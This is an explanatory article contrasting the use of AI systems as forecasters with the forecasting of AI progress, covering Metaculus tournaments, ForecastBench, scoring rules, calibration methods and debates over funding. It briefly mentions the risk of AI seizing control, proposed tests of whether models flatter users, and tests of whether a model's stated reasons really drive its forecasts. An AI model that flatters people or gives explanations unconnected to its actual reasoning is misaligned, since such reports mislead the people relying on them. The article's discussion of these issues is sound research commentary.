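# Forecasting with AI and Forecasting About AI: How the Two Research Agendas Differ

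## What is the difference between forecasting with AI and forecasting about AI?

"AI forecasting" can mean using AI systems to predict events of any kind, such as elections, wars or share prices. It can also mean predicting the future of AI itself, including what it will be able to do and when, how widely people will use it, how much money it will make, and how it will affect jobs and economic growth. Both have a following in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and among hobbyists and researchers who treat forecasting as a skill they can measure and improve.

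Suppose someone asks an AI system for the chance that Britain holds a general election before the end of 2027. *Polling guru John Curtice cautions Burnham over early election ‘gamble’* (Self, 2026) is an example of relevant news. It reports the polling expert's warning in October 2026 that an early election would be "a gamble" for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, because a Labour lead of about seven points might still not produce a majority. The system searches the news, weighs what it finds and answers 10%. Someone else asks a mathematician for the chance that any AI system will score at least 90% on a particular set of research-level problems by the same date, and the mathematician answers 60%. (Both percentages are illustrations.) People call both of these "AI forecasting", although only the first forecast was made by AI and only the second is about AI.

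The system that answers the election question is an AI forecaster. It is usually built around a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude, a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a language model plus a "scaffold", a second program that uses prompts and tools to guide the model through a long research process.

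The mathematician's 60% is a forecast of AI progress. The set of problems is a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with an agreed way of marking them, used to compare AI systems. Both forecasting with AI and forecasting about AI involve benchmarks, which causes some of the confusion between them. The mathematician is predicting a benchmark score. A researcher testing an AI forecaster uses a benchmark made up of forecasting questions, and the score measures how well the AI forecasts.

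### Who forecasts, and what the forecast is about

A forecast can come from a person or an AI, and it can be about AI or something else. Metaculus, a website that has collected forecasts from the public for twelve years, has examples of all four combinations. It also pays experienced forecasters, called Pros, to answer some of the same questions as AI forecasters, which it calls bots. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* lists questions on which one group did far better than the other, and two of these questions are enough to fill a table of the four combinations.

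| | The forecast is about something else | The forecast is about AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A person forecasts** | Pro forecasters gave a 6% chance that China's youth unemployment rate for August 2024 would be above 18%. It was. | Pro forecasters gave a 0.7% chance that a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of a forecasting contest, the Quarterly Cup, in early 2025. One did. |
| **An AI forecasts** | Bots gave the same unemployment question 62%. | Bots gave the same contest question 81%. |

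Forecasting with AI is the bottom row of the table, where an AI makes the forecast, and forecasting about AI is the right-hand column, where AI is the subject. They overlap in the cell where an AI forecasts AI. The top left cell, where people forecast ordinary events, belongs to neither, though both take most of their methods from it.

Forecasting with AI studies how well AI systems make predictions, while forecasting about AI studies the future of AI itself. Someone who tests an AI forecaster wants many questions that resolve soon and cover unrelated topics, so that the score reflects the forecaster's skill rather than the quirks of one topic. In a bot tournament in the first months of 2026, Metaculus scored 297 questions from 17 categories, including AI, elections, space, sport and cryptocurrencies. Someone who studies the future of AI cares only about the AI category, may have to wait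 years for an answer, and will use any method that works, whether a survey, a trend line or an AI forecaster.

The contest question shows why the shared cell needs separate treatment. The Pro forecasters had looked up the standings, where the two bots they checked were 277th and 299th, and one of them wrote that the bots would probably stay there. The bots failed to find their own rank and relied on a general impression that AI keeps improving, yet they were right despite having less information. Metaculus picked the question because the gap between the bots and the Pros was so wide, so it doesn't show how such contests usually turn out. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats "Can AI forecast AI progress?" as an open problem, separate from how well AI forecasts everything else.

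Some cases are hard to place in the table. People who forecast now often use language models themselves, and Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. The practical test is whether a person or the AI decides the final number. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* has the rule "No human in the loop" for this reason. It can also be unclear which column a question belongs in. One question in that tournament was whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would file papers for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. The question is about an AI company, but the answer depends on lawyers and investors at least as much as on the technology.

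A forecast about AI forecasters is the easiest case to misplace. In its 2026 review, Metaculus extended the trend in bots' scores in a straight line and projected that simple bots would overtake the Pro forecasters around June 2027. People made this projection about what AI will be able to do, so it belongs in the top right cell with the mathematician's 60%, even though the ability is forecasting.

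### One phrase in two senses

The EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, has a tag called "AI forecasting". The tag's page, in wording from July 2022, defines it as "trying to predict a variety of outcomes related to AI" and gives the arrival of human-level AI as the leading example. The readings listed there are also about predicting AI, and include reports on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach some advanced level.

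The posts under the EA Forum tag cover both forecasting with AI and forecasting about AI. By April 2026 they included Metaculus' reports on three of its bot tournaments, the announcement of a fourth, and the launch of ForecastBench, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems forecast. In one of the tournament reports, Metaculus describes 44 bots competing for $30,000 on 402 questions. The forum's log from late 2024 shows that the ForecastBench announcement and a tournament report were tagged within weeks of an essay on whether AI progress is hitting a wall.

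People probably filed tournament results under this tag because the name fitted. The tag's definition covers only predictions, and the results measure what AI can do today. They are still relevant to readers who follow AI progress, and the tag also holds other measurements of AI, such as work by the evaluation group METR on how long a task AI can complete.

Metaculus has used the phrase "AI forecasting" in both senses. In October 2022 it advertised jobs on an "AI forecasting team", whose members would make forecasts on "an enormous set of questions concerning the trajectory of AI". Less than two years later, Metaculus' *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* used the phrase for four bots-only contests, with $120,000 in prizes, on questions about the world in general. The job advertisement and the announcement of the spring 2026 contest now have the same Forum tag. The newer sense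 seems to be becoming more common. Metaculus' 2026 review and Alexander's essay of November 2026 both have "AI forecasting" in their titles, and both are mainly about AI forecasters.

Forecasting with AI and forecasting about AI have different track records, so the claim "AI forecasting is now very accurate" can be roughly true or badly wrong depending on which is meant. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pro forecasters' lead over the best bots in the latest Metaculus tournament was too small to distinguish from chance. But Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and gives the example of the 5% chance they assigned in summer 2026 to AI solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year.

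### Questions, resolution and base rates

Both activities use forecasting questions, which ask for the probability of a future event and are resolved, or settled, by a rule the question's writer fixes in advance. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) creates some of its questions by filling a template with public data. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date, which is resolved using a database of conflicts and protests. Each of these questions asks for eight forecasts, for dates from a week to ten years ahead, so some will not resolve until the 2030s.

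Their other questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out only if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 30 cents, the traders are in effect giving the event about a 30% chance. On a platform such as Metaculus, people enter probabilities directly, and the site combines them into one.

Before anyone can score the mathematician's 60%, the question writer has to decide which version of the test counts, how many attempts the AI may have, and whether to accept a result that a company reports about its own system. A question about whether an election took place is easier to resolve, because everyone will agree on the answer.

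When a forecaster knows little else, the natural starting point is the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. In Metaculus' spring 2025 bot tournament, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "No", compared with about 70% on the site's main list, according to Metaculus. Questions tend to be about whether something new will happen, and usually it does not. The instructions Metaculus gives its own bots therefore include a reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time".

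Base rates can mislead when a pattern breaks. On the Chinese unemployment question, the Pro forecasters relied on the rate's usual seasonal fall after July. But the July figure had jumped, and the bots gave more weight to the chance that the jump would last.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is valuable, but it doesn't measure whether a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. A fifth of the yes-or-no questions in the spring 2025 tournament resolved "Yes", so a forecaster who answered 20% to every one of them would have been perfectly calibrated.

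Some people forecast more reliably than others. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going, and wondered what made them experts. Tetlock went on to collect and score forecasts on a large scale, and found a small group of people, now called superforecasters, who kept doing better than the rest. Most of them earned the title on questions about politics and economics that resolved within about a year, so it is unclear how far their skill extends to forecasting a fast-changing technology over a decade. Tetlock is also one of the researchers behind ForecastBench, where superforecasters provide the standard for AI forecasters to match. Metaculus uses a separate group, its Pro forecasters, for the same purpose, and chooses them for their track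 record and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

### The Brier score

To compare forecasters, one has to turn probabilities and outcomes into a number. The most common way is the Brier score, which Karger and colleagues use for yes-or-no questions. Write the forecast f as a number between 0 and 1, and let the outcome o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is then

(f − o)²

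averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. Take a forecast of 70%. If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is the mark of someone who claims to know nothing.

The squaring has a purpose, which is to make honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, she can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is no better than saying 50%. In general, when the true chance is p, the expected score is

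(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is smallest when f equals p. The second term does not depend on the forecast. It comes from the event's own uncertainty, so even a perfect forecaster's score includes it.

A Brier score means little unless you know which questions it came from. Someone who answered every question with the overall share that resolved "Yes" would score 0.16 in a tournament where that share was 20% and 0.21 in one where it was 30%. The second tournament is harder, so a forecaster who scores 0.18 there may be more skilful than one who scores 0.15 in the first. Comparisons between people and AI forecasters are most reliable when both answer the same questions at the same time.

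The questions in the table show how the score treats large errors. On Chinese unemployment, the Pro forecasters' 6% scores 0.88 and the bots' 62% scores 0.14. On the contest question, the Pro forecasters' 0.7% scores 0.99, close to the worst possible score of 1, while the bots score 0.04. By this measure, the Pro forecasters' two mistakes were about equally bad. Metaculus bases its own scores on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The natural logarithm of 0.06 is about −2.8 and that of 0.007 is about −5.0, so the penalty is much larger for being nearly certain and wrong. It grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero.

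## Who works on each, and what is it meant to achieve?

People who forecast AI progress mostly want to know what to do about AI and how soon. People who build AI forecasters want better forecasts on any subject where mistakes have serious consequences, and hope these forecasts will help governments and companies make fewer such mistakes. The two groups overlap and share funders. They also tend to assume that AI will change the world a great deal before long. Much of the case for building AI forecasters therefore rests on a forecast of AI progress.

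### Why forecast AI progress?

Funders and researchers have to commit money and careers before anyone knows how AI will turn out. Suppose a foundation wants to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. If it expects very capable systems within three years, it should pay for things that work quickly, such as safeguards for existing models. If it expects them in thirty, it may do better to train a generation of researchers. Estimates of risk matter earlier, when the foundation decides how much to spend on AI and how much on malaria or pandemics.

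Besides the date, a planner needs to know whether AI improves mainly because companies buy more computing power or because researchers find better algorithms. A government that wanted to slow AI down could restrict chip sales in the first case, but would have far fewer ways to do so in the second. The speed of the change also matters. If AI's effects build up gradually, industry and governments will probably put thousands of people to work on the obvious safety problems, and a small charity should look for the problems they will neglect. If the change is sudden, there may be no one working on safety beyond the few people who already do.

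Moving a forecast from 2038 to 2035 seems enough to change some people's plans, since three years is a long time to someone choosing a doctorate or to a government timing an export control. Some people who accept the points above still doubt that it would, but they have better reason to doubt that anyone can forecast AI that precisely.

People act on forecasts of AI progress whether or not the forecasts are reliable. Rosenberg (2026), in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, points out that the careers charity 80,000 Hours gives advice based on timelines, and that much of the AI company Anthropic's policy work reflects its chief executive's forecast of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute and founded it with Philip Tetlock and others, therefore wants forecasts to be specific and wants a record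 of who made them. Economists, for instance, strongly influence policy on AI and jobs, and some AI researchers think economists badly underestimate what is coming. If both sides write down their predictions now, governments will be able to see in a few years which side to trust.

Such a record is useful even if most of its forecasts are poor. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, helps run a yearly survey in which hundreds of people predict benchmark scores, AI revenue and other indicators a year ahead. In the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Lifland says the survey has two purposes, to show how fast AI is moving compared with people's expectations and to find out who predicts it best. Neither purpose is to provide numbers for important decisions. Lifland spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 survey and still thought running it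 was a borderline decision.

Other forecasts are meant to inform decisions directly. Several AI companies have scaling policies, in which they promise stronger safeguards once their models reach certain levels of ability. To write one, a company has to estimate how much a given ability raises the chance of, say, a biological attack, and how much a given safeguard would lower it. There is no long record of past cases, so the company has to rely on judgement. Rosenberg's institute collects such judgements from experts and superforecasters.

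### Why build AI forecasters?

The simplest argument for forecasting with AI is that a panel of good human forecasters is slow and expensive, so only a few questions ever get one. Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, argues in its *Request for Proposals* for work on AI and forecasting that AI forecasters are cheap, available on demand and able to take many questions at once. It expected them to match the best superforecasters soon, possibly before 2030. Rosenberg thinks AI may soon make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and faster. A policy researcher could then ask her exact question, upload confidential documents, and get an explanation along with the forecast.

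Cheap AI forecasts would also make it practical to ask for many conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a major cyberattack if AI companies adopt a particular safeguard. Comparing this with the chance if they don't adopt it gives an estimate of how much the safeguard reduces the risk, provided the forecaster has separated the safeguard's effect from the effects of whatever might lead companies to adopt it. People tire of answering hundreds of these questions, but an AI forecaster can answer thousands.

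A second argument is that forecasts are a public good, which everyone can use whether or not they paid for it. Prediction markets already produce huge numbers of probabilities, but traders choose the topics. Marcus (2026), in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, estimates the markets' volume at about $500 billion a year and complains that they produce odds on every basketball player's statistics and on bitcoin's price over the next five minutes. Traders also have little reason to explain their forecasts, because an explanation helps their rivals. An AI forecaster needs no prize or profit to take up a dull but important question, and its operator can have it publish its sources and reasoning. The operator will struggle to charge for a forecast that anyone can read, so supporters look to grants for funding.

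The most ambitious argument is about avoiding catastrophe. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), the researcher Lukas Finnveden uses "epistemics" to mean how a society finds things out and decides what to believe, and expects AI to take over much of that work. Finnveden argues that almost nobody in power wants AI systems to seize control or humanity to die out, so if either happens, it will most likely be because powerful people misjudged the danger. Better judgement would therefore prevent most of the harm. Finnveden's personal estimate of the probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This assumes that people with accurate beliefs would act on them even when a competitor did not, which critics of forecasting doubt.

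Finnveden offers reasons to think that what people do now could change AI's effect on judgement, though he considers them less solid than the rest of the argument. People who start with poor ways of finding things out will have trouble recognising better ones, so the poor ones can persist. People may also be more willing to support an impartial method before they learn that it contradicts them.

Finnveden also suggests which projects a charity should fund. AI companies are improving their models anyway, so a small project can easily spend a year on a weakness that the next model doesn't have. He recommends working on problems that more computing power alone won't solve and that industry has little reason to work on. One example is using AI to write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions, which researchers can use to train and test AI forecasters. Another is running experiments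 to find which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth when the answer is hard to check.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) reconsiders the question now that AI does more of the research and programming. Two years earlier, the main obstacle to useful tools was weak models. By 2026, it was more often that nobody had built the tools. As AI takes over that work, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong tool quickly, and the remaining difficulties will be checking that tools are accurate and getting people to trust the right ones. A mediocre tool that becomes popular early could stay popular by recommending itself.

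Forethought considers forecasting one of the easier cases because people can eventually check forecasts against events, and good forecasters can build a visible record. It also thinks investors are probably willing to pay for forecasting already. If companies will pay to improve accuracy, a charity may achieve more by funding important questions and independent testing. Forethought makes an exception for very long-range forecasts, which nobody can check in time. Many of the most important questions about AI need forecasts of this kind.

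Better AI forecasters might also speed up the AI development that their funders worry about, for instance by producing useful training data. Coefficient Giving judged the net effect more likely to be good, partly because its grants were small and partly because they would fund uses of AI models rather than work to make the models more powerful.

### Which organisations do what

Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project work mainly on forecasts of AI progress. Epoch studies trends in AI, including the hardware and algorithms behind it, and the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, which describes one possible course of AI development in detail. The companies FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen mainly build AI forecasters. Their products are for questions of all kinds, including questions about AI.

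The Forecasting Research Institute works on both. It runs ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly asks experts what they expect from AI. In his replies to Marcus, Rosenberg says that most of the institute's funding has gone to studies of AI's future or to automating forecasting research. Metaculus also works on both. It has run bot tournaments and worked with the forecasting company Hypermind on a contest about AI development, with questions on hardware, benchmark scores, research trends and economic effects. Open Philanthropy's contract with Hypermind was for $121,124, according to the grant notice reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*.

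Two grants show how closely the subjects are tied. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus forecasting tournaments* records $532,400 for contests between language models and people. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute forecasting benchmark* records $100,000 towards a benchmark for language models, in collaboration with the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory. Both grants were for forecasting with AI, but the money came from a programme for testing AI agents on realistic tasks, within Open Philanthropy's work on the risks of advanced AI. The funder wanted to measure how capable AI had become, including at forecasting.

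Results from the two agendas can serve the same purpose. Rosenberg says that senior US national security officials took an interest in ForecastBench's projection that AI would catch up with top human forecasters within about a year. They were presumably interested in the forecasts that AI might soon supply, but the projection was itself a forecast of AI progress.

### How the funding grew and shrank

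Open Philanthropy had supported forecasting for years before making it a separate grantmaking area. Tereick (2024) announced the change in February 2024 in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, and later added a link to a reply because so many readers questioned whether forecasting deserved charitable money. The programme, which later became the Forecasting Fund, paid for forecasting platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments, and attempts to get decision makers to use forecasts.

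The fund's call for proposals had two parts. The first, AI for forecasting, covered AI forecasters and tools for related work, such as breaking a vague question into parts that someone can forecast. The second, AI for sound reasoning, covered projects such as fact-checkers and tests of whether a model flatters its users. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million, and expected more projects in the first part because it had a clearer idea of what it wanted there. The fund was mainly interested in decisions about AI and biotechnology that officials and company executives might soon have to make in a hurry, but it did not require applicants to work on catastrophic risks.

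Applications closed on 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving added a notice that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer than it had announced. The fund became inactive on 30 March.

Coefficient Giving did not explain the closure in its February notice or on its page about the fund. A general shortage of money is an unlikely reason. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published between the notice and the closure, reports that total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, to over $1 billion. According to the fund's page, "key forecasting grants" will continue through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. Forecasting projects there presumably have to compete with other ways of preparing for advanced AI. That should be easier for forecasts of AI progress than for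 a general-purpose AI forecaster, because their relevance is plain.

The change has affected smaller groups. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (2026), Sempere told readers in April that a grant related to the newsletter would not be renewed. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026), Ozzie Gooen announced that the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which makes software for estimating uncertain quantities, would stop developing new tools and doing new research after about seven years. Gooen was leaving for a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind, and mentioned tight computing budgets and growing concern that advanced AI might arrive soon. Gooen has long argued for AI tools that improve people's judgement, and this concern helped draw him away from building them.

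Asked about raising money for similar work, Gooen said that most funders in effective altruism now concentrate on other areas, such as technical AI safety, and that the Forecasting Fund and the FTX Future Fund had both "closed fairly quickly". There is at least one new source. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund focuses on AI safety and governance, and includes forecasting among the fields that support them.

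### Is forecasting worth the money?

Marcus argues that it is not, even though he has a stake in the opposite view as a forecaster who was ranked first for about a year on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. He estimates that effective altruists have put nearly $100 million into forecasting. He accepts that a few speculative grants made sense at first, because the payoff could have been very large. But he thinks such funding has to stop when the payoff doesn't come, and he sees no important decisions that forecasting has clearly improved. Other causes have clearer results, such as hundreds of millions of hens out of cages or about 200,000 lives saved by malaria nets. He suspects that forecasting keeps its funding because people in the movement enjoy it, and that its supporters started with a tool and then looked for problems to use it on.

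Rosenberg replies that forecasting research should be compared to the work of a think tank or a statistics website, rather than to work on hens or malaria nets, because its benefits are spread thinly over many readers and are hard to trace. He says his institute has informed AI companies' scaling policies and advised senior US security officials, but that most details are confidential. In one public case, the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, and the results showed that people's disagreements about AI's effects were not about progress on those benchmarks. Coefficient Giving told the institute that these findings had helped prompt a call for proposals for better benchmarks.

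That is a real decision, but it is a modest return on such a large sum, and the organization that made it already funded forecasting and took it seriously. Outsiders can't weigh the confidential cases. Even where forecasts have influenced decisions, they may not have improved them. One critic of Rosenberg's reply notes that superforecasters in the same tournament gave only a 1% chance of human extinction from AI, calls the figure "ludicrous", and suggests that advice based on such views may have made companies' policies worse. Rosenberg answers that superforecasters and specialists have mostly agreed on the narrower questions his institute advises about, such as AI and biological weapons. That agreement is reassuring only if the specialists are right, and he admits to being "underwhelmed" by how well both groups have predicted AI capabilities.

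Another commenter observes that little remains of Rosenberg's defence without its examples about AI. If so, forecasting research should have to justify its cost against other AI safety spending, which is a harder test than being better than nothing. Rosenberg broadly accepts the comparison and argues that somebody in AI safety has to measure what is happening, and that a small share of the billions going into AI policy is a reasonable price for it.

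Marcus argues mainly against paying people to forecast on platforms. Cheap AI forecasters would resolve his complaint about cost but not his complaint about use, because an official who has no use for a $10,000 forecast may have no use for a $10 one either.

#### Numbers without reasons

If a minister hears only that there is a 30% chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack next year, she can't tell whether the forecasters knew what her own advisers know, how the figure should change after tomorrow's news, or what she could do to lower the risk. A good track record helps only with the first question, and not much if the forecasters earned it by forecasting elections. FutureSearch made this complaint in a 2024 essay, *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*. Coefficient Giving agreed that accuracy alone often fails to convince decision makers, and asked for tools that would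 write the missing explanations.

Human contestants seldom give reasons for their forecasts, but AI forecasters can do so with almost no extra work. Those reasons may not be what produced the forecast, though. The call for proposals suggests testing this by asking a model to justify an answer, changing the factor it cites, and checking whether the answer changes. If a model attributes its 30% forecast to weak security at power companies but still answers 30% when told that the security is excellent, its explanation is a poor guide to how it produced the forecast.

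Lifland goes further and thinks the numbers are often the less valuable part. He is more excited by long investigations, such as *AI 2027*, that give people new ways of thinking about a problem. Marcus replies that *AI 2027* makes bold predictions that could make people who worry about AI look as if they had raised a false alarm. Lifland shares this worry. In the scenario, most of the human staff at the leading AI company can no longer contribute usefully by June 2027, and he thinks many readers would still give the authors some credit if this happened in 2030. Rosenberg would like both detailed reports by experts who disagree and forecasts from a larger group, but he says the reports don't exist yet for most major topics.

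#### Forecasts that nobody uses

An accurate, well-explained forecast can still have no effect. Acting on it may require a manager to admit a mistake, drop a favourite project or give up some control, and a better Brier score doesn't make any of these easier. Sempere sees a related weakness in prediction markets, which settle questions clearly but produce answers that are hard to connect to real decisions, so their operators are tempted to turn them into casinos.

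Part of the trouble is the choice of questions. Coefficient Giving points out that learning a candidate's chance of winning has risen from 45% to 60% gives most people no reason to act differently. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful, because somebody has to decide on the tax. Rosenberg likewise finds that decision makers benefit most from conditional forecasts about policies, which prediction markets have no good way to produce.

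A manager may still not want to know the forecast. One remedy is to agree beforehand on how to respond to it. A company might commit to delaying a product if the estimated chance of a serious fault exceeds 10%, so that ignoring the estimate later would mean openly breaking a promise. Finnveden proposes impressing AI companies and governments with AI forecasters before the most important decisions, so that they have time to invest in the forecasters and prepare to use them.

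## How does an AI system produce a forecast?

A language model can forecast in one step, by reading a question and writing back a probability, but most AI forecasters do more. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, places them on a scale from this single prompt to agents that research a question on the open web. In an agent, the scaffold lets the model choose an action, such as a search, and see the result before choosing the next one.

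A Metaculus bot tournament in spring 2025 included the question of whether the reference website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July. President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed in January. The correct answer was No. Murphy (2026) later ran a new AI forecaster, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), on the question five times and published the steps of one run in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*.

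### From a question to a probability

The forecaster first has to know exactly what would count as a Yes. For WorldAtlas, it matters whether the new name has to appear on a map or an article's title is enough. Prediction markets often put such details in a separate set of rules. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a system they had built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They used a language model to merge each market's title and rules into a single yes-or-no question.

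BLF then works in up to ten steps. At each step, the model reads what it has found so far, chooses its next action and updates a short structured note containing a probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. In the published run, the probability started at 50%. The first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail, with a base rate below 1%, and the model lowered the probability to 5%. It then found that Google Maps had already adopted the new name, and raised the probability to 65%. Seven more steps of searching did not change the estimate. In its final answer, the model lowered it to 28% without any new search result. It combined two points from earlier steps, reasoning that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which someone has to redraw, and that such sites take one to three years to update.

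Keeping the note seems to help some models. On questions from prediction markets, it lowered the Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but made no clear difference with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Despite its name, BLF makes its updates informally rather than calculating them with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Murphy also tried using the rule, with a model rating how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. The best version scored 0.117 on 80 questions, against 0.088 for the informal updates. For one group of questions, mostly about seasonal data such as temperatures, BLF uses a simple statistical method instead of the language model because that method did better.

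Alur and colleagues measured how much search improves forecasts. On ForecastBench questions, their system scored 0.123 without search (lower is better). It scored 0.117 with three searches written in advance, and 0.114 when the model chose each search based on the previous results. The difference was far larger on 64 market questions that were still open when the system answered them. It scored 0.10 with search and 0.36 without, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. The model's training data had ended more than a year earlier, so without search it had no information about recent events.

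Some earlier studies found no benefit from search, partly because they gave the model the market price, which already reflects much of the news. On ForecastBench's market questions, a model with the price but no search scored 0.103, while repeating the price would have scored 0.096. With both search and the price, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.075. When an AI forecaster has seen the price, its score partly reflects the traders' judgment.

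Splitting a question into parts may also help. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an agent wrote three to five smaller questions for each of 500 main ones, and a model researched and forecast the smaller ones first. The Brier score on the main questions fell from 0.141 to 0.132. The extra research was done two days later, so it may have included slightly fresher news.

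### Repeating and combining

BLF's five runs on the WorldAtlas question ended far apart, because different searches led to different pages. Their average was 57%. Averaging protects against an unlucky run, and the Brier score shows why. Write m for the average of several forecasts f of the same event, and o for the outcome. Then

average of (f − o)² = (m − o)² + variance of the forecasts

The variance is never negative, so the averaged forecast always scores at least as well as the runs on average, and the improvement is largest when the runs disagree most. Here the averaged forecast scored 0.32, and the runs scored about 0.36 on average. The run that ended at 28% scored 0.08, but nobody could have known in advance that it would be the best.

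The AIA Forecaster averages the forecasts from ten runs, which improved its ForecastBench score from 0.118 for a single run to 0.114. On another set of questions, most of the gain came from the first five runs. Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove, so some builders mix models from different companies.

Giving all the forecasts to another model and asking for a better one worsened the AIA Forecaster's score to 0.117, because the second model put too much weight on outliers. Alur and colleagues got a better score, 0.1125, with a "supervisor" that looks for points on which the runs disagree, such as the right base rate, and does new searches to settle them. The supervisor's forecast replaces the average only when its stated confidence in the change is high. Murphy tried a similar method in early experiments and found it less accurate than a plain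 average, so the gain may not carry over to other systems.

### Correcting the result

Many systems adjust the combined probability before submitting it. The usual method, Platt scaling, works on the logit of a probability, which is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If p is the original forecast and p′ the corrected one, then

logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p)

If a = 0 and b = 1.5, the logit is multiplied by 1.5, which is the same as raising the odds to the power of 1.5. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which become 8 to 1, or about 89%. A forecast of 20% becomes about 11%, and a forecast of 50% does not change. Forecasts move away from 50% when b is above 1 and towards it when b is below 1.

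The other number, a, moves every forecast up or down. The models that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average forecasts of 37 to 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. A negative a would reduce this upward bias. Builders can choose the values of a and b that would have worked best on past forecasts.

Whether the correction helps depends on how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster says 80% on many questions. Changing those forecasts to 89% improves the Brier score if more than about 84% of the events happen, which is the midpoint of the two forecasts, and worsens it otherwise. The correction therefore helps a forecaster that is too cautious and harms one that is well calibrated or too confident. On any single question, it helps only if the forecast was on the right side of 50%. It would have moved the WorldAtlas average from 57% to 60%, further from the truth.

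Language models are often too cautious. In an example from Alur and colleagues, a model estimated that a swimming record was more than 99% likely to survive any given week, then lowered its forecast to 97% to allow for unlikely events. Their system uses a = 0 and b = √3 (about 1.73), a value they took from earlier theoretical work to avoid tailoring it to their own test. With this last step, the complete system scored 0.108.

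The right correction can differ between models and between kinds of question. Alur and colleagues got a smaller gain when they fitted the values on a different benchmark. Murphy found no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose forecasts tended to be too confident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and too cautious on those from the statistics service DBnomics. A single b above 1 would improve the DBnomics forecasts but worsen the Polymarket ones.

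### Which parts matter most?

Metaculus based its 2026 review on 11 of its own analyses and about 80 outside sources. It rates evidence as strong when several sources agree and the effect is significant, and as moderate when there is only one source or the effect is marginal. Many of the figures come from a survey of 39 bot makers after Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament. The points in the table are peer scores, which compare a forecaster with others on the same questions.

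| What Metaculus recommends | Main figures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use one of the best current models | In the first four tournaments, simple bots on such models reached the top five | Strong |
| Build a good scaffold | The top five bots beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question | Strong |
| Let the model search in several rounds | Removing search made the AIA Forecaster's score on open markets 3.6 times worse | Strong |
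| Combine three to seven runs from different models | 86% of prize winners combined forecasts | Strong |
| Apply Platt scaling | The Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions | Strong |
| Cap extreme probabilities | 47% of the top 15 did so, against 29% of the lower half of winners | Moderate |
| Calculate base rates carefully | 40% of the top 15 did so, against 7% of the lower half | Moderate |

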